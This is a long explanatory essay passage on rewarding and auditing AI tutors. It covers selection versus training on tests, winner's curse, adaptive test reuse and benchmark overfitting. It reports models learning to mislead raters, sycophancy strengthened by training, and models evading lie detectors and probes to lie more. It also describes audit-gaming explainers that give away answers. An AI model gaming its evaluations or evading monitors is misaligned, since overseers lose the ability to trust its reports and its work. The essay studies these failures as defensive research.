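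Some older evidence against using people's judgments as a reward has also weakened. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious faults in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who found that models became more convincing but no more correct. The questions were about long stories, which the training program had cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the automatic scorer never saw the stories. With a newer model and the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings, and the researchers behind it still accept that optimising for human feedback can lead models to mislead. But it suggests that a model is much less likely to learn to bluff when it has the information to answer correctly and the scorer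 can recognise a correct answer.

The main weakness in the case for rewarding learning is that neither TutorRL nor its successor has been tried with human learners. Both used the same small language model as the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* acknowledges that a tutor may adapt to that model's errors, and that people have moods, limited working memory and misconceptions that the model lacks. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, hardly any research has thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

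The choice of simulated learner may make a big difference. *StudentSim* describes a chess tutor whose reward was the improvement in a simulated player's next move. When GPT-5.4 played the student, competitive players found 71.6% of the trained tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before training. The drop is only three explanations out of 74, so it could easily be chance. A tutor trained with a simulator built from real players' games reached 90.5%, but its reward also penalised misdescribing the board, which may account for much of the improvement.

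The comparison of the four rewards is also limited, because the researchers trained each version once, at one size, and judged it from one saved copy. Their intervals cover variation between problems, but not variation between training runs with different random choices. The difference between 31% and 61% of solutions handed over is probably too large to be an accident of one training run, but some of the smaller differences may well be. The researchers claim only to have identified which behaviour each part affects, not to have shown that every part is necessary.

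Their best-supported result also weakens the case for using learning gain as the main reward. The two gates, which judge the teaching and ignore the learner's score, did the most to stop the tutor from handing over solutions. The simulated gain hardly changed without them, but a separate count of handed-over solutions showed that they were needed.

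## Why rejecting versions with a test differs from training on it

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that discarding an AI system because it failed a test is very different from training it on the test, even though both leave developers with a system that scores well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on using safety checks in training, summarises his argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) MacDermott was writing about tests for misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, but the reasoning applies to any test that a bad system can learn to pass, including tests of an AI tutor's learners.

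### The arithmetic of discarding failures

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an explainer, and one idea in ten produces a version that teaches learners to understand. The other nine produce versions that only coach learners to repeat a procedure without understanding it. The audit passes 90% of the versions that teach and fails 90% of the versions that coach.

Of 1,000 versions, 100 teach and 900 coach. The audit passes 90% of the versions that teach and 10% of those that coach, which is 90 of each, so half of the 180 versions that pass are good. If the developers discard every version that fails and train a new one from another idea, the first version to pass has a 50% chance of being good, compared with 10% for a version picked at random. Since 18% of versions pass, they will have to train about 5.6 versions on average (1/0.18) to get one that passes.

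Suppose the developers put the audit score in the reward instead. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to game, meaning that a small change in weights can turn any bad version that fails into a bad version that passes. For example, a coaching explainer might fail only because the procedure it drills doesn't match the questions. Training can change the drill much more easily than it can turn the explainer into a good teacher, so it will probably produce a coach that passes. Nearly every version then passes, and the chance that a passing version is good falls back to about 10%.

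The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule. The 10%, as MacDermott acknowledges, is a judgement about what training will probably do, because nobody can be sure how a new term in the reward will affect training.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it almost certainly speaks French. The other puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, and the first to claim the money may have looked up the translation.

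Discarding versions that fail the test helps less when good versions are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of versions are good, meaning they teach the learner, and these are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a version that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

### How the audit wears out

The calculation is simpler in odds, which compare the number of good versions with the number of bad ones:

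odds that a passing version is good = likelihood ratio × odds that any version is good

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a good version passes divided by the chance that a bad one does, which here is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The starting odds that a version is good are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1.

The ratio may not stay at 9. Bad versions can start to pass the test more often even if the score is never in the reward, for instance because developers revise their training data after seeing the results. The table shows what happens if good versions always pass 90% of the time and make up 10% of all versions.

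| Bad versions that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing version is good | All versions that pass | Average number of versions to get a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 90% | 1.1 |

As the audit wears out, more bad versions pass, so the pass rate rises just as it would if the versions were improving. Suppose it rises from 18% to 45%. Perhaps 40% of bad versions now pass, so only one pass in five is good. Or the audit may be as accurate as ever and the share of good versions may have risen from 10% to about 44%, so seven passes in eight are good. The developers can't tell from the pass rate which has happened, so they need another measure of understanding.

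### Versions that share their faults

MacDermott's calculation treats each version as an independent draw. In practice, one team's versions usually share a base model, a judge, much of their training data and the team's ideas about good teaching, so if one version only coaches, the next probably does too.

In the extreme case, either all of a team's versions teach or none do, with a 10% chance that all do. If the first version passes, it has a 50% chance of being good, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10% again. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A team that keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not its approach works, so across many such teams only 10% of the versions that finally pass are good, the same share as without the audit, even though the audit is as accurate as before.

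Real teams are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of a team's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but the first version to pass is good 35% of the time instead of 50%.

One reply to MacDermott reasonably concludes that every failure should lower the developers' opinion of their whole approach. So anyone outside the team who hears that an explainer has passed its audit should also ask how many earlier versions failed.

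### When earlier scores shape later versions

MacDermott concedes that real developers use the scores of earlier versions to decide what to try next, rather than just drawing from a list. This undermines the 50% figure, which assumed that bad versions pass 10% of the time. That rate described versions made without any knowledge of the audit.

The loan explainer's developers, for example, responded to a score of 61% by adding training examples on missed payments. The new examples made the next version more likely to be good if learners had been confused about missed payments, but they also made a bad version more likely to pass if they happened to resemble the test questions. The score goes up in both cases, and after several such revisions nobody knows the likelihood ratio.

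Still, MacDermott thinks this process is much more like trying things at random than like reward training. That seems plausible, because developers get far less information from a dozen audit results than a training algorithm gets from thousands of scored lessons, and because statisticians have worked out limits on how much damage a given number of looks at the results can do.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) suggests why it matters whether new versions keep appearing. In its simulation, each model is a collection of "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate real value. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. When the copies were exact, stricter selection made little difference to where the population ended up. Random changes during copying gave selection new variants to choose from. Under equally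 strict selection, the average test score ended at 0.96 with these changes and 0.70 without them. But stricter selection did not raise the real value. In the populations with random changes, it fell from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strict selection, on a scale where the typical beneficial belief is worth 0.7.

Eicher also reports that populations that drew 10% of their beliefs from a harmful but high-scoring group ended up with 32% harmful, high-scoring beliefs. But the 32% counts such beliefs from every group, so some were probably there at the start. The simulation is also very abstract. It shows that selection on a fixed test can raise scores without raising value, but not how quickly this would happen to a real explainer.

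Developers can also drift from discarding versions into training on the test without changing the reward. In a common technique called rejection sampling, a model writes several answers, an automatic scorer picks the best, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Despite the name, this changes the model's weights to favor answers that score well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on models with known faults. The procedure tended to weaken some of the faults but systematically strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If the loan explainer's developers picked out the lessons after which learners scored best and trained the next version on them, they would be training on the audit.

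### The highest score, and the cost of failures

The developers MacDermott describes stop at the first version that passes. Real developers often train several versions and keep the one with the highest score, which is riskier if a few versions have found a way to cheat.

Suppose that out of every 100 versions, 10 teach well and score between 70% and 80% on the audit, 2 give away the answers and score 90%, and the other 88 score below 65%. If developers keep the first version to score at least 70%, it has an 83% chance (10 in 12) of being one that teaches well, however many versions fail first. If they instead keep the top scorer, they will choose a version that gives away the answers whenever they have one. The chance of that is 18% if they train 10 versions, 64% if they train 50 and 87% if they train 100. The drawback of a pass mark is that developers don't use the difference between a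 version at 71% and one at 79%, which may be real.

A lead on the test used for selection can also disappear on another test. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that look for patterns in DNA, and scored each program on 15 artificial data sets. The best programs averaged 0.89 out of 1 in runs with a minimal prompt and 0.80 in runs with an elaborate prompt modelled on the scientific method. On a separate benchmark with 53 data sets, a program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874 and one from the elaborate prompt scored 0.877. The model saw its scores between attempts, so the minimal prompt's original lead may have come from revising programs to suit the test as well as from selecting the highest scorers.

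Discarding failed versions also costs money. This is affordable for a small tutor that takes 10 to 12 hours to train. Training an average of 5.6 versions would take about 60 hours, and paying 400 adults for a short session with each version would cost around $5,800. Larger systems cost far more to train, and their developers may not be willing to discard several versions.

With the original figures, a team that can make only three versions has a 55% chance that none passes. If its policy is to release the last one anyway when all three fail, its overall chance of releasing a good explainer is about 23%, because a version that fails the audit has only about a 1% chance of being good.

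### When training on the test comes out ahead

A reply to MacDermott on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, accepts Bayes' rule but points out that training affects both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio. Training on a test usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the starting odds by producing more good versions. It improves the final odds only if it multiplies the starting odds by more than it divides the ratio.

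Suppose that rewarding the audit score raises the share of explainers that teach from 10% to 60%, but makes good and bad versions equally likely to pass. Passing is then no longer evidence that a version is good, but 60% of the versions that pass are good, compared with 50% if the developers only discarded failures. The odds that a version is good before the audit rise by a factor of 13.5, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 2, while the ratio of the good versions' pass rate to the bad versions' falls by a factor of 9. The developers also save money because most versions pass at the first attempt.

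If the same training raises the share of good versions only to 30%, the odds that a version is good rise less than fourfold, and discarding versions that fail the test works better. Even then, a team that can build only one version should train on the test, because its chance of a good explainer is 30% with training and 10% without it.

Mild training could be better than either extreme. Suppose a small weight on the test score raised the share of good versions to 30%, and bad versions still passed only 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and a passing version would have a 56% chance of being good.

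Training on a test can also make a pass slight evidence that a version is bad. Explainers that have learned to coach for the exact questions might pass 95% of the time, while good ones might pass only 80% of the time because they spend part of the lesson on material the test leaves out.

The reply suggests that training on a test may help most early on. A finished system might game the test easily, but a weaker one might find it simpler to do what the developers want, and those habits could last. If an explainer is rewarded for its learners' answers before it can detect patterns in the questions, it might get used to checking what they have understood. This is speculative, although tutors rewarded for learning gains in the simulated-learner experiments asked many more guiding questions, which nobody had rewarded directly.

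Some evidence from outside teaching suggests that training on a proxy can help. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came from probes, small classifiers that used a model's internal activity to estimate whether a correction was sound. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own internal activity. The full system made 58% fewer false claims, but only about 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 30% fewer false claims.

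The quality of the proxy seems to matter a lot. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by FAR, a research organisation, in which a lie detector influenced the reward. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work once models train against it.

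### Which measures to train on and which to hold back

By 2026 much of the argument was about which proxies to use in training and which to reserve for checking the result. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, observes that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour. Many safety researchers accept rewarding proxies based on a model's outward behaviour but object to rewarding what probes find in its internal activity. Nanda sees no principled reason for the distinction and thinks experiments should settle it.

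One commenter objected that developers need at least one detector they have never trained on. If they train only on behaviour, they can still look at the reasoning or internal activity behind it. If they also train on the internal activity and the warning signs disappear, they can't tell whether the fault is gone or only hidden. Nanda replied that developers can examine a model's internals in many ways, and that training on one may leave others intact.

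Both sides therefore want to hold something back, but they disagree about how much. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some proxies and perhaps many, and suggests that a varied enough set might be so hard to fool all at once that developers could train on all of them. Critics answered that without a held-out measure nobody would know whether this had worked. The critics' argument seems stronger to me, because the case for a varied set depends on a prediction about training that only a held-out measure could confirm.

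Another participant would sort measures by how strongly developers may optimize for them. Developers would train on almost none, use some to choose between versions, and keep the most trustworthy for deciding whether to stop altogether. The audit-only proposal reserves every comprehension test for auditing explainers, but a team could instead reward scores on one kind of test and reserve the others for audits.

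How well that works depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose the developers have two audits, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. If their mistakes are unrelated, a version that passes both has a 90% chance of being good. If both audits pass exactly the same coaching explainers, the second adds no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. A team that rewards scores on multiple-choice questions and audits with other multiple-choice questions will probably miss any trick that exploits the format. Asking learners to explain the idea in their own words a week later is more likely to expose it.

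Writing new questions of the same kind may not be enough either. Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain every hundred steps or so than about a frozen probe. A new probe can probably still read a model that has learned to evade a frozen one, but constant retraining pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe of that type.

The equivalent for an explainer would be a reward based on new test questions every week. Giving away particular answers would stop working, and the explainer would have to raise scores on that type of question in general. Much of that would be real teaching, so constantly renewing the test is probably less harmful here than it is for probes. But a trick that works on the whole question type would keep working each time the questions changed, and an audit using more questions of that type would not detect it.

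Developers could measure the overlap between tests directly, as one commenter on the essay suggested for misalignment detectors. They would train an explainer on one test, count its remaining faults, and check how many of those the other tests still caught. If a delayed test exposed most false beliefs about loans before training but few of the remaining ones afterwards, training on the first test would have made the delayed test less effective too.

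## The statistics of consulting the same audit repeatedly

If a team audits several equally good versions of an explainer, their scores will still differ by chance, and the version with the highest score will look better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It arises even when the team trains every version before seeing any results. If the team revises its explainer after each audit, the explainer also gradually adapts to the particular questions in the test, and ordinary error bars do not account for that.

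### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose the developers compare 20 equally good versions of the loan explainer with the leaflet, each in a separate audit of 400 new people. Each score is the true lead over the leaflet, which all 20 versions share, plus a normally distributed chance error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the version with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

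The chance that all 20 errors are below x points is Φ(x/2)²⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This chance is one half when Φ(x/2) is 0.966, which gives x = 3.6. So half the time, the winner's score is at least 3.6 points too high. The average excess is 3.7 points, slightly above the median because the largest error is occasionally much bigger. With 100 versions, the same calculation gives a median of 4.9 points and an average of 5.0.

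Real versions differ in quality. Suppose their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. A version's lead over the average version is then the sum of two independent parts, quality and luck, which have the same distribution. Someone who knows only the sum has no reason to credit one part more than the other, so the best estimate is that half the lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and noise:

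expected real lead = apparent lead × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Here both variances are 4, so the share of the lead that is real is 4/8, or half. With four times as many learners, the noise variance would fall to 1 and the share would rise to 80%. If the standard deviation of quality were 1 point and that of the noise stayed at 2, the share would be 20%.

| Versions audited | Winner's average excess if all are equally good | Winner's apparent lead if quality also varies by 2 points | Real part of that lead |
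|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The developers are right to pick the winner, since it is better than the average version, but they shouldn't report the score it won with. A second audit of the winner alone, with new learners and new questions, would give an unbiased estimate of its quality.

The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of versions. For the loan explainer's dozen versions, it is about 3.3 percentage points, less than a quarter of the rise from 61% to 75%.

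Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in prompt tuning, where a program tries many instructions for a language model and keeps the ones that score best. They tested 11 models on maths and law questions with two tuning methods. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high, depending on the subject and method. With one method on the law questions, relying on that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default instructions in 29 of 44 comparisons. However, Zhang and colleagues measured these errors against a rule that mixes the candidates instead of always using the top one, so some of the gap comes from the difference between the two rules, not from luck.

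### How far selection moves a system

Researchers often measure how much a system has been optimised by how far it has moved from where it started, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For selection, this is the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes that selection produces. The literature mostly applies it to picking the best of n answers from one model, but the arithmetic is the same for picking the best of n versions.

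Rank every version the team might have trained from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A random version is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The distance is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so

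distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This comes to 2.0 for 20 versions and 3.6 for 100.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that no two versions get the same score. Suppose a team's training produces only two kinds of explainer, equally often, and one kind always scores higher. Selection can at most raise the chance of getting the higher-scoring kind from 50% to 100%, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, however many versions the team trains.

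The distance does limit how much selection can gain from luck. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof that moving a distance K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K). For noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit is 4.0 points for the best of 20 and 5.4 for the best of 100, not far above the exact values of 3.7 and 5.0.

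But the distance doesn't measure harm. If a team picks the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions, it moves a distance of up to 2.9 and ends up with an explainer as good as any other. If 2% of versions get the top scores by giving away answers, the limit is still 2.9, but the team will probably pick one of those versions. The harm depends on what the high-scoring versions have in common, which the formula doesn't include.

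Small changes can also do more damage than large ones. Adding one false rule about flat-rate loans would barely move the loan explainer but could mislead learners, while rewording every sentence would move it a long way and might not change their understanding at all. Gao and colleagues make the same point about language models in general. They found that reward training moves a model much further than best-of-n selection does for a similar improvement, and they advise against using distance to compare the two methods.

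The problem is worst when extreme errors are common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones occur far more often than in a normal distribution, keeping a system close to its starting point does not protect against those errors. An audit score can't go above 100%, which limits how large its errors can be. But an explainer that gives away answers can still cause an error of 20 or 30 points, which would almost never happen if errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

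### When later versions depend on earlier scores

We have assumed so far that the team trains all its versions before looking at any scores. In practice, it looks at one score, changes something and looks again. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

Suppose every audit of the loan explainer uses the same 30-question form, drawn from a large item bank. By chance, the form has proportionally more questions on missed payments than the bank does, and fewer on comparing loans. The developers didn't know this when they built the first version, so its score was as likely to be too high as too low. They then try a change that spends more time on missed payments, see the score rise and keep it. Another change improves the comparison of loans but barely affects the score, so they drop it. Each version keeps the changes that this form overrates, so the errors accumulate instead of averaging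 out.

Testing new learners at each look does not prevent this. It makes the chance error from the choice of learners independent between looks, but the chance error from the choice of questions stays the same because the form does not change.

An ordinary error bar assumes that the version and the questions are independent. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing test data breaks this assumption as soon as one result influences what the analyst tests next. A single reuse can be enough, as in a simulation they cite by the statistician David Freedman, where none of the candidate variables was related to the outcome. Picking the variables that looked significant and then running a regression with them on the same data produced apparently significant relationships.

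The cost of adaptivity shows up in how large a test has to be. For k versions fixed in advance and a test of N independent items, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²N)

Under this formula, being 95% sure that every score is within 5 percentage points of the truth requires 738 items for one version, 1,660 for 100 versions and 2,580 for 10,000. The number of items grows as log k, so extra versions require few additional items.

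If each version can depend on earlier scores, the number of items may have to grow as √k. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that roughly this many items are enough if the auditor adds a suitable amount of random noise to each score before releasing it. If the auditor releases exact averages, the number needed can grow in proportion to k. Going from 100 looks to 10,000 therefore multiplies the size of the test by about 1.6 when the versions are fixed in advance, by 10 when the number of items grows as √k, and by 100 in the worst case with exact scores.

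These guarantees hold even against the worst possible analyst, who may be trying to fool the test. The real damage also depends on how much the team learns from the scores. If a team has consulted the audit 12 times and learned only whether each version passed, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible histories. Each history leads to one next version, so a guarantee that covers 4,096 fixed versions at once also covers whichever version the team builds next. With 1,000 items, that version's score is within 7.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence, compared with 4.3 points for a single version chosen without seeing earlier results. If the team saw each score to the nearest percentage point, there are 101¹² possible histories and the margin widens to 17 points.

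### An attack that uses only the scores

The worst case is easy to produce. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a test with a hidden answer key and see only their overall score. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject. For a test with N yes-or-no answers, the steps are:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them.
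2. Look at the k scores, which will all be close to 50%.
3. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

With 4,000 questions, a random sheet's score typically differs from 50% by about 0.8 points. The sheets that the attacker keeps average about 50.6% correct. Each sheet's advantage is tiny but independent of the others, so a majority vote combines them. From 400 random sheets, the attacker keeps about 200, and their majority vote scores about 57%. The gain grows as √(k/N), in line with the general theory.

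None of this gain carries over to new questions. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the competition scored entrants on 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final answers were no better than chance on the other 8,000.

A comprehension test has far fewer than 4,000 questions. On a test with 30 true-or-false questions, a dozen random answer sheets would be enough to raise the score by about 13 points.

A team developing an explainer can, without intending to cheat, follow much the same steps as the attacker who submits random answer sheets. It does this if it tries many small changes, keeps every change after which the score rose slightly, and combines them all. The team would probably gain less than the attacker, because it can affect the answers only through what learners understand, and because chance differences in who took the test hide some of the information about the questions.

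Blum and Hardt also found that the attack mostly fails if entrants learn a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. Among 400 random sheets, only about 7 set a new record (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/400), because each record makes the next one harder to reach. This leaves the attacker with about 7 useful sheets instead of 200. More generally, the number of possible histories of reported scores stays small, so the number of items needed to track the best score accurately grows only as log k. This may help explain why many reused tests hold up well in practice, since developers who respond only to clear improvements on their best version are in effect following this rule.

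### One overall score or several

A good audit of an explainer produces several scores, which might separately measure recall, transfer to new problems and the accuracy of learners' confidence. Developers can then disagree about which version of the explainer is best.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that letting users choose how to weight the scores can remove the protection that comes from tracking only the best score. In a small example, restated here as scores out of 100, the first version gets 90 for recall and 10 for transfer, the second gets 60 for both, and the third gets 10 and 90. If the two scores count equally, the second version sets a record with 60, and the audit reports nothing about the third, which averages 50. But the third is the best for anyone who cares mainly about transfer. If users may choose their own weights,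 each version is the best for somebody, so the audit has to report something about all three.

With a fixed number of sub-scores, the number of items the test needs still grows as log k, but the factor multiplying log k grows exponentially with the number of sub-scores. Once there are about log k sub-scores, the test needs about √k items, as many as it would need to report every version's score accurately. The test needs this many items even if the audit only names the best version for each set of weights and gives no scores.

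Allouah and Duchi also attacked four well-known tests of language models, each with five to ten sub-scores. Their attack resembles the one with random answer sheets. It uses two existing models to create thousands of "routers", each of which sends each question to one of the two models at random, and then combines the routers that looked good into a final one by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw all of a router's sub-scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every sub-score and better on at least one.

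| Average over four tests | Overall records only | Sub-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions (90th percentile of trials) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones | 49% | 95% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. The difference between the conditions makes sense given how much the attacker learned. On HELM Capabilities, one of the tests, the overall records gave the attacker information about 2 random routers on average, and the sub-scores about 1,018.

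These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one test and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any team could test with human learners. Allouah and Duchi say they have shown a vulnerability but don't know how often it affects ordinary development.

An experiment with AI research agents suggests that overfitting to a reused test depends heavily on what the agents are trying to do and how much of the test they can see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents improve models on eight machine-learning tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each, tested on the same data throughout. When the agents saw only an overall score, their results on the reused data stayed close to their results on held-out data. The researchers then gave them the individual test items, told them to maximise the score by any means and, for several tasks, made the test easier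 to memorise. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused data was more than 10% better than on the held-out data. The close match in the first condition comes from single scores on tests that mostly had at least 5,000 items, so it may not hold for a short form with several sub-scores.

An audit with three sub-scores is a mild case in Allouah and Duchi's theory, which doesn't give the size of the multiplier for so few. But the winner's curse alone is noticeable. Suppose the overall score is the plain average of the three sub-scores and has 2 points of noise. If the errors in the sub-scores are independent, each sub-score has about 3.5 points of noise. A team with 20 equally good versions has 60 sub-scores, and the best of these will be about 8 points too high on average. If the team then decides that this sub-score mattered most and reports it, the average error will be more than twice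 the 3.7 points it would have been for the best overall score.

If the team fixes the weights before the first audit and responds only to the weighted total, the audit counts as one score in the theory, however many parts it has. Comparing versions on one sub-score at a time also uses up the test fairly slowly, since the number of sub-scores has to be about as large as the number of looks before the penalty reaches √k. The test is used up fastest when the team can choose freely among all possible weightings. Teams should still look at the sub-scores, because an overall score can hide the faults the audit is meant to find, but doing so uses up the test faster.

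### Two kinds of wear

An audit can wear out in two ways, and most of the mathematics above applies to only one of them. A version's score on a form has three parts:

score = understanding + blind-spot gain + luck of the form

The luck of the form is how much higher the version scores on these particular questions than it would on the whole item bank. The blind-spot gain is how much the whole bank overrates the version. This can happen if every question in the bank is multiple choice, so that a trick for eliminating wrong options helps on all of them, or if no question in the bank would expose the false rule about flat-rate loans.

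If repeated audits have favored versions that happen to suit one form's questions, a fresh form exposes this kind of wear. Suppose the loan explainer's first version scored 61% on both an old form and a new one from the same question bank, and its last version scores 75% on the old form and 71% on the new one. The best estimate is that 4 of the 14 points gained on the old form came from its particular questions. This estimate is rough, because if each score has 2 points of independent noise, the difference between the last version's two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points.

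The other 10 points could be real understanding or blind-spot gain, and new questions from the same bank can't separate the two. Similarly, the tutor that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained on their adaptation metric kept its higher scores with learners it had never seen, and only human raters exposed the fault.

A bigger test also helps with only one of the ways that repeated use makes an audit less reliable. More questions reduce the effect of which ones happened to be chosen, but a trick for eliminating wrong answers works as reliably on a thousand multiple-choice questions as on thirty. A bigger test may even make the trick easier to find, since there is less noise to hide its effect on the score.

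The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they can do. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always predicts higher true quality, so selecting on luck wastes effort but doesn't make the explainer worse. Gao and colleagues used a large scoring model as the true standard and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against a small model's score, the true score rose at first and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause that fall, so either the errors included rare, very large ones, or the small models had systematic faults that harder optimisation exploited.

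The limits based on what the developers learned from the audit also provide little information about blind spots. Bertran and colleagues tested for overfitting by giving a fresh agent a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens (word fragments) long, and no access to the test data. The agent failed to match the original score at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints but at only 6 of the other 64, because so short a description can't hold details about thousands of individual test items. However, a trick that exploits a blind spot, such as "Teach learners to pick the figure just above their first answer", fits easily within 128 tokens. This trick would raise scores on every form in the bank, and a second team could reproduce it from the description alone. A developer familiar with multiple-choice exams could also think of it before first consulting the audit.

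## How long held-out tests have lasted in machine learning and in schools

The theory of reused tests mostly describes what a determined attacker could do. In practice, machine-learning researchers have used the same few test sets for years with little sign of harm, while some American school tests became misleading within two to four years. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers in the two fields usually checked the old test against different kinds of new test.

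### Rebuilding a test from scratch

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet is much larger and has many more categories. Researchers train image-recognition programs on most of the photographs and test them on the rest. Many teams have used scores on the same test photographs to choose their designs, so the best programs might score well partly because of quirks in those photographs.

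Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2018 and 2019 by collecting new test photographs in the same way as the originals. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises their results, reporting that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the programs ranked in much the same order as before. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest and highest-scoring programs should have lost the most, because their designers had the most old scores to learn from. More likely, the new photographs were slightly harder for every program.

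In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle and also found little overfitting. While a competition runs, the site shows entrants their scores on one part of a hidden test, and it uses another part for the final ranking.

### Tuning on the test deliberately

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by breaking the rule against tuning on test data. They took eight model designs for each of five tasks and trained each design with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the size of each training step. They picked the best combination twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test. They repeated this 30 times for each design, training 36,000 models in total.

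Using the test set for selection raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.99 to 1.58 points on a paraphrase recognition task with far fewer examples. The ranking of the eight designs did not change on CIFAR-10, and on the paraphrase task only two nearly tied designs swapped places.

The researchers also trained models directly on the test data to see how badly they could overfit. On MNIST-1D, a small artificial task, the designs averaged between 54% and 65% when the researchers chose settings properly. Choosing settings on the test added about one point, whereas training on the test brought every design to 100%. The test data therefore inflated scores far more when used for training than when used to choose between finished models. An explainer couldn't memorise a comprehension test this directly, because it can only raise its score through its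 learners' answers.

Choosing models by their test scores had so little effect partly because the same settings often scored best on both sets of data. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing on the test gained nothing, almost always because choosing on either set gave the same model. Models trained on the same data also tend to make the same mistakes, so each new score adds little to what earlier scores showed. Versions of an explainer that share a base model and most of their training data are probably protected in the same way.

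However, the researchers chose all their settings at random, without using earlier scores. They acknowledge that a person who revises a model by hand after each result could overfit more, and that one search cannot show what happens when a whole field reuses a test for years.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred puzzles

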